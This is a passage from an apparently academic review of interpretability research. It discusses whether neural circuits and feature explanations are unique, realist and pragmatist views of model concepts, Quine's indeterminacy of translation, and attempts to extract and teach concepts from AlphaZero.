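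The totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. With only six hidden neurons, the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so there is little data to rule out wrong explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. A richer task therefore seems to help, though it did not make the explanation unique.

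They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers, which had only a few neurons, contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' output. Each of these circuits can be combined with all the earlier layers to form a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the choice, because several may be equally simple, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique if it allows prediction and control. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

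Two circuits can reproduce the same outputs and still lead to different predictions about what happens when a researcher switches off a neuron that belongs to only one of them. Both circuits may be able to compute XOR, but the search does not support the stronger claim that the network uses either one to do so.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested whether such circuits are unique in pretrained language models. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model must identify the main character, Simba. For each question of this kind, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. The answer counted as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

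Twelve neurons have 2¹², or 4,096, subsets, so Yavuz could test every one. Yavuz used the questions that each model had answered correctly with a sufficient lead.

| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by 12 random neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two subsets that share no neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
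| Llama 3.2 1B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

So the full group was rarely necessary, and for 17 of 28 questions, two non-overlapping subsets could each flip the answer. This was more common when the model was less confident, as measured by the margin between its scores (logits) for the right answer and the intermediate one. Two such subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin.

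Yavuz calls this link exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after seeing the Qwen results. Qwen also had the largest margins, so some of the difference may be due to the model rather than the level of confidence.

However, the link is to be expected because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five of them flip the answer, so the group contains two separate sets that can do so. If the margin is 4, it takes nine, and any two sets of nine out of 12 must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so finding two separate subsets may show only that the answer was easy to change, not that the model has two mechanisms for producing it.

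The experiment also covers only subsets of the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected, and only at the last token of the prompt. It measures which neurons can change an answer, whereas Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits that can compute an answer on their own.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) develops statistical tests for proposed circuits. The criteria are that the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Of the six circuits tested from the literature, those that researchers had built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

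Localisation is most directly relevant to whether a circuit is unique. If the rest of the model cannot produce the behaviour without the circuit, no circuit made entirely of other components can produce it either. A circuit that shares some components with the first might still produce it.

### What "name mover" adds

Researchers often name the components of a circuit after their roles. The best-known examples come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which describes a circuit in GPT-2 small for the task with Juana and Kristi. Its "name movers" are attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the recipient's name and make the model more likely to output it.

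Measurements show that these heads raise the score of the right name. Calling them "movers" also implies that they do this by copying what they attend to, which separate evidence supports. Wang, Variengien and colleagues passed the vectors for names through each head's output weights and checked whether the same name came out among the top five tokens. It did more than 95 per cent of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

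The word "name" adds the claim that the heads copy names specifically. Prompts whose answer is always a name cannot test this claim, because a head that copied any word selected by earlier heads would behave the same way. Prompts where the word to copy is a city or a tool would distinguish the two possibilities.

As Yavuz notes, this circuit also has backup heads, which take over when a researcher switches off the main ones. The term "backup" describes what these heads do during that experiment, but not what they contribute in ordinary use, when the main heads are working.

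Another experiment by Yavuz shows that a large effect could suggest the wrong name for a group of neurons. Qwen3 0.6B answered questions about capital cities, and setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin of the right answer by 27 per cent. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result carried over to new questions about capitals. These results might have led a researcher to call the 12 "capital neurons", but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the answers, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The answers depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital.

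The name "negative name mover" was too narrow for one of the heads in the GPT-2 circuit. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had used it for heads that make the right name less likely. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of these heads on ordinary text and found that if earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, the head lowers that word's score, whether or not it is a name. This description accounted for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect. It also covers the original task, where earlier layers predict "Juana", which is already in the prompt.

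## Whether a model has concepts of its own

Replacing "negative name mover" with a broader description makes sense if there is a correct description to move toward. Researchers disagree about whether there is one and whether people have the concepts to state it.

### The case for definite features

Realists hold that a trained network has definite features and runs a definite algorithm, so an investigator can be right or wrong about them. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, mechanistic interpretability is realist because it aims to discover the one true algorithm behind a behaviour. A clear example is Peng and colleagues' theory that models have basic features and that sparse autoencoders can recover them.

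Realists can point to successful prediction. It would be surprising if a description that existed only in the researcher's mind kept working in new cases. For example, someone going by the names of the "Texas" and "California" features would correctly predict that swapping them changes Claude's answer to "Sacramento".

Geiger and colleagues come close to realism when they write of an algorithm encoded in parts "native to how the system works". They expect such an algorithm to carry over to new inputs, and one that depends on a contrived translation to fail on them. They also favour looking for simple algorithms, because people describe a task by looking for short, general rules, and there is evidence that both people and neural networks generalise by finding such rules.

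But they do not conclude that each network has one correct description. Suppose a network compares pairs of faces and wrongly treats one pair of different faces as the same. The algorithm "check whether the faces match" fits every other case and implies that the network misrepresented that pair. Adding the exception to the algorithm makes it fit every case, but it then no longer implies a mistake. To say that the network made a mistake, a researcher must prefer the simpler algorithm to the more accurate one. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this preference could be justified if the larger system treats the response as an error and tends to correct it. Without something like that, the preference comes from the researcher.

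Some of the best evidence for realism comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that probes could predict many human chess concepts from its activations, which imitation of human players cannot explain. The concepts became predictable around the time AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing fastest. This suggests that the probes did not simply work them out from the position of the pieces, which the network received from the start. However, the probes could find only concepts on the researchers' list. A method without labels also split the activations into parts that people could interpret, but people still had to decide what each part represented.

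### Convergence across separately trained models

If separately trained models learn the same features, those features are harder to attribute to one researcher's choices. Pierucci and colleagues summarise a dispute about whether this happens. Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). Gröger, Wen and Brbić defend a weaker version, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. After correcting the similarity measures for model size, they found much less evidence of overall convergence, but the models still represented the same inputs as close neighbours.

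Researchers can compare two models by giving both the same inputs and checking which inputs produce similar activations in each model. They cannot compare the activations number by number, because the numbers have no common order. A global measure compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. A local measure might list the ten requests closest to "Please send me the invoice" in each model and count how many appear on both lists.

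Comparing two networks by their similarity tables requires a correction for network width. Unrelated vectors in a space with very many dimensions are almost at right angles, so in two very wide networks with random, unrelated activations, every input would be similar to itself and to almost nothing else. The two tables would look alike even though the networks had nothing in common, and the resemblance would grow with width.

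Even perfect convergence of this kind would not show which features a model has. Rotating all of a model's activations preserves every distance and every list of neighbours, but changes what each neuron responds to. A dictionary with separate features for colours and shapes can describe the same set of points as one with a feature for each combination of the two. Sparse autoencoders often learn different features even when they are trained on the same model.

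Models may also converge because they learn from much the same human text and images. Pierucci and colleagues add that agreement between models does not make a feature intelligible, since two models could both learn a distinction that no person has a concept for.

### Explanations as simpler models

Pragmatists judge an explanation by its usefulness for prediction and control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position and makes it precise by treating an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the network. The researcher makes three choices: which questions the explanation should answer and how often each matters, which kinds of explanation to allow, and how to measure a wrong answer. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error:

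L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

D measures the difference between the two answers. In this framework, no network has a single correct explanation independent of a purpose. But once a researcher has fixed the three choices, the explanation with the lowest error is determined objectively. The explanation is identifiable if only one has that lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

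Suppose a direction in the politeness example follows the word "please". If every polite request in a set contains the word and no rude one does, the explanations "politeness" and "please" both have an average error of zero. If the researcher adds rude requests containing "please" until they make up a tenth of the set, the error of "politeness" rises to 0.1, while that of "please" stays at zero. Removing requests can never separate two explanations that both have zero error, because each will still be correct on all the requests that remain.

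*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. An explanation is underspecified when the data are consistent with many predictive accounts, a problem that mainly affects probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders. The behaviour itself may also be overdetermined, meaning that several causes in the network could each produce it alone. This mainly affects experiments on circuits.

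Suppose two attention heads both detect politeness, and the model replies "Certainly" if at least one of them is active. A researcher who keeps only the first head finds that it is enough to produce the reply, and one who keeps only the second finds the same, so they might report different circuits. They can't choose between the circuits by simplicity, because the two heads have identical roles. But if they replace the output of each head separately and then of both together, the reply changes only when both are replaced, which shows that either head is enough.

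The paper recommends these richer interventions for overdetermination and a narrower class of allowed explanations for underspecification. Narrowing the class does not always work, because even a single direction can track the word "please" rather than politeness, in which case the researcher needs different texts.

A realist would object that "politeness" was wrong all along, even when no case in the test set showed the error. According to the paper, its framework does not require rejecting realism. A realist who wants to find the true algorithm also needs evidence that singles it out, so both sides have reason to ask whether an explanation is identifiable.

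Joshi and colleagues still disagree with pragmatists about when to stop testing. They criticise a form of pragmatism that Neel Nanda and others proposed in 2025, which measures progress by success on well-chosen substitute tasks. Success on a substitute task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would pass the substitute but fail the goal. For example, a detector for the word "please" could pass every test on the company's files and then fail with a rude customer. A pragmatist can add rude customers to the test questions, but has to think of them first. The framework therefore makes the researcher's choices visible but doesn't remove the need to make them.

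### Findings relative to the investigator's tools

Joshi and colleagues treat every finding as relative to what the investigator can do to the model. They use "affordance", a term borrowed from the psychologist James Gibson, for what a particular interaction makes it possible to discover. Their example is two iron filings that an investigator can tell apart only with a magnet. The filings differed before anyone brought a magnet, but an investigator without a magnet could not have justified calling one of them magnetic.

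For language models, a method called a sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in unknown ways. Under stated assumptions, it provably recovers the properties that vary between the texts in each pair. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate the two. The researcher supplies no labels but still influences the result by choosing texts that vary in some ways and not others. Joshi and colleagues, some of whom developed the method, call this "relocating supervision".

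They therefore want each claim to match the interactions behind it. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. Some of these may only reflect how people in the field usually talk, since the study treated ordinary words such as "encodes" as causal claims.

Joshi and colleagues compare interpretability to a first meeting with speakers of an unknown language, where an utterance that seems to mean "cold" could refer to temperature, discomfort or something metaphorical. They cite the philosopher W. V. Quine, whose argument in *Word and Object* (1960) goes further than theirs.

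Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" and "brief stage in the life of a rabbit" fit equally well, because all three are always present together. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one.

The linguist might point to the ears and then the tail, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" seems to favour "rabbit" over "rabbit part". But the linguist had to translate the words for "is the same as" before asking. If those words mean "belongs together with", then "yes" also fits "rabbit part". A change in the translation of one word can always make up for a change in another. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, a stronger claim than saying that the linguist cannot find out.

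A magnet settles the question about the filings, so that example supports only the weaker claim that findings depend on the tools used so far. Quine's problem is closer to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. In that theorem, an unrestricted alignment map can compensate for any difference between two algorithms, much as a new translation of "same" compensates for a new translation of "gavagai".

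Researchers can block such compensation by allowing only simple maps or by testing the map on new names. Quine would accept a preference for simple translations as good practice, but would deny that it reveals a further fact about meaning. A realist can reply that a map that works on new inputs has captured something a lookup table has not. This gives some reason to favor the map over a lookup table, but it doesn't help choose between two translations that make identical predictions everywhere.

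### More properties than descriptions

Joshi and colleagues accept that interpreters may find structure that people have no words for. Pierucci and colleagues focus on this possibility, proposing that language models may represent and use distinctions that no human concept adequately matches. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for "foreign".

One argument is that if a network has infinitely many possible internal states, some properties of those states have no finite description. Every set of states defines a property, which the states in the set have and the others lack. A description is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. By Cantor's theorem, an infinite collection of states has more subsets than can be numbered this way, so there are more properties than descriptions.

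Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states, N, and 2ᴺ properties. One could in principle describe each property by listing its states, but most of the lists would be far too long to use. Ten on-off switches already have 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ properties. An alphabet of 100 symbols allows only about 10²⁰⁰ descriptions of up to 100 symbols, so almost all of these properties have no description that short.

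The mathematics is correct, but it applies equally to a panel of switches, which has no concepts. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions that a network neither tracks nor uses. Which ones a trained model uses is an empirical question that the count does not help answer.

A real network's code and weights are a finite description of any property it computes. This description is useless to a reader, but it shows that the problem is not a shortage of descriptions. People can also have a concept without being able to describe it, as when they recognise a face. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish having a word from having a representation. Russian has different basic words for light and dark blue, but English speakers can see the difference too.

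They have a better argument, based on how researchers search for concepts. Probes need labels, and methods that compare contrasting texts need a contrast that someone has thought of. Even when a method uses neither, researchers usually judge its results by whether they can name them. So it is unsurprising that published findings are mostly familiar concepts, and this is poor evidence that models contain nothing else. Training on human text is another reason to expect familiar concepts, as Pierucci and colleagues accept, so we cannot tell from published findings how common unfamiliar ones are.

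Research on communication between networks provides some indirect support for the idea that a model can have concepts of its own. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Kottur and colleagues in which agents trained together solved their task almost perfectly using messages that people could hardly interpret. In another study, agents that had first learned human language drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the task. These results concern messages rather than activations, but they show that networks can make use of a code that people can't readily interpret.

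### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers identify a representation when they can locate it reliably, measure when it is active and change it with repeatable effects. They can do this without being able to interpret it, that is, to say in human concepts what it distinguishes.

To find a candidate, Pierucci and colleagues would start with a stable internal structure, such as a direction or a curved surface in activation space. They would change it and compare the effects with those of equally large random changes. Because a search through many structures will turn up some striking effects by chance, they would repeat the test on new data with a procedure fixed in advance. They suggest summarising the evidence as a Bayes factor:

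BF = P(data | an effect specific to this structure) / P(data | context and general disturbance only)

A value well above 1 supports a specific effect but does not show that the structure lies outside human concepts. For that, they require that attempts to describe the structure remain weak or unstable while its behaviour stays the same.

This last criterion is difficult to apply. If ten descriptions fail, an eleventh may succeed, or the structure may be a mixture that the model does not use as a unit. A more basic objection comes from Donald Davidson, who argued in 1974 that we could have no good reason to attribute a set of concepts to someone if we could translate none of them. Pierucci and colleagues can answer that interventions provide a reason that doesn't depend on translation. But interventions show only that a structure has effects, and a researcher still needs some account of what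 it tracks before calling it a concept.

The examples given of xeno-representations are all hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music and a late branch in a computer program. The label "broken expectation" would roughly describe this feature but miss whatever more specific pattern the model uses. Another feature makes distant words more likely to share a letter. That effect would be odd but easy to describe.

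A researcher who starts from the model's side can wait to name what they find, but they still choose which layer to study, what form a structure may take, which inputs to use and which effects to measure. If they search for directions, they will not find a distinction that the model spreads across many layers.

### Concepts taken from AlphaZero

The most developed attempt to start from the model's side is a study of chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The method had four steps:

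1. Compare two versions of AlphaZero of different strength, and keep positions from its games where they prefer different moves.
2. For each of these positions, find a vector v that separates the continuation AlphaZero prefers from worse ones in its search.
3. Keep the vector only if a weaker network can learn from positions that illustrate it.
4. Keep it only if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games.

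In the second step, they minimised the sum of the absolute values in v, to keep it sparse, under the condition

v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every move t

where z⁺(t) is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation and z⁻(t) the activation after t moves of a worse one. (As written, v = 0 also satisfies this, so a solver needs a further requirement, such as a minimum gap.) The inequality is reversed when the plan is to avoid something.

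For the third step, the student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. This requirement removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. In the examples Schut and colleagues show, students trained on a concept improved more on unseen positions for that concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

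The fourth step used AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857, although the positions were about equally varied. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the main directions in the AlphaZero-game activations than from those in the human-game activations. This removed another 27.1 per cent of the vectors.

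Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
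| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent after. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But the standard error across concepts, calculated from their counts, is at least 0.3, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero.

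In one puzzle, AlphaZero's plan was to move a bishop forward, provoke a pawn move, and then retreat the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had moved it straight away. The pawn move weakened the black king, so a later sacrifice of the white queen worked. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and went from solving none of the four puzzles for this concept to solving two. Schut and colleagues described the concept as using tactical weaknesses for long-term aims, but admitted that it is not clear exactly what its examples have in common.

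The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also describes a failure with a concept that involved playing for space while behind in material. Before the lesson, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle. In a similar puzzle after the lesson, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because Black had a reply that tries to keep the extra material.

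Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the lessons may simply have encouraged the players to look for counterintuitive moves. The study compared the student networks with others trained on random positions, but it had no comparison group for the grandmasters. Showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would test this explanation.

It is also uncertain whether the concepts were new to people. The novelty test uses AlphaZero's representations of positions from human games, so it measures which positions came up, not what the players were thinking. The grandmasters also found a quarter of the moves before any lesson.

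This method depends less on the researcher's vocabulary than a probe does, since no one named or labelled the concepts in advance. But it still depends on the researcher's assumptions. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a sparse direction and that one concept explains a plan, and they chose which layers to search. They also kept only concepts that another network could learn quickly, which may have excluded the strangest ones. The results suggest that people can learn something from AlphaZero's distinctions without having words for them, but they provide no evidence about distinctions that people could never learn.

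### New words for a model's concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words where existing ones would mislead. Its premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity followed the sentiment of a text fairly well and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", to remind readers that it may differ from the human concept in ways nobody has yet worked out.

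They argue that a good word has a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys little. They consider a complete map of a network's circuits too detailed in the same way, and tests of its outputs alone too general.

Hewitt and colleagues largely grant the objection that ordinary language can already describe anything at length, but reply that a long description is hard to combine with other words. For example, it would be hard to talk about houseboats if we had to explain what a house is each time. They also dispute the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway, arguing that models with superhuman abilities are more likely to widen the gap.

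They also coined words that a language model can use. For each word, they added a token to the model's vocabulary and trained only that token's vector. One word stood for a human notion of response length and another for variety among responses. The researchers used these words in ordinary prompts to control the length of answers and to get more varied ones. A third word stood for the model's own notion of a good response and helped them see what kinds of response the model favours.

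The words for length and variety introduce human concepts to the model. The researchers defined these words through examples of preferred responses, so their meaning depends on the choice of examples, as with a concept direction. The third word comes closer to a concept of the model's own, but the researchers chose to ask about quality, so it cannot reveal a distinction they had not thought to ask about.

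A new label also doesn't settle what it refers to. Labeling a direction "politeness" with a subscript M would not show whether the direction responds to politeness or only to the word "please".
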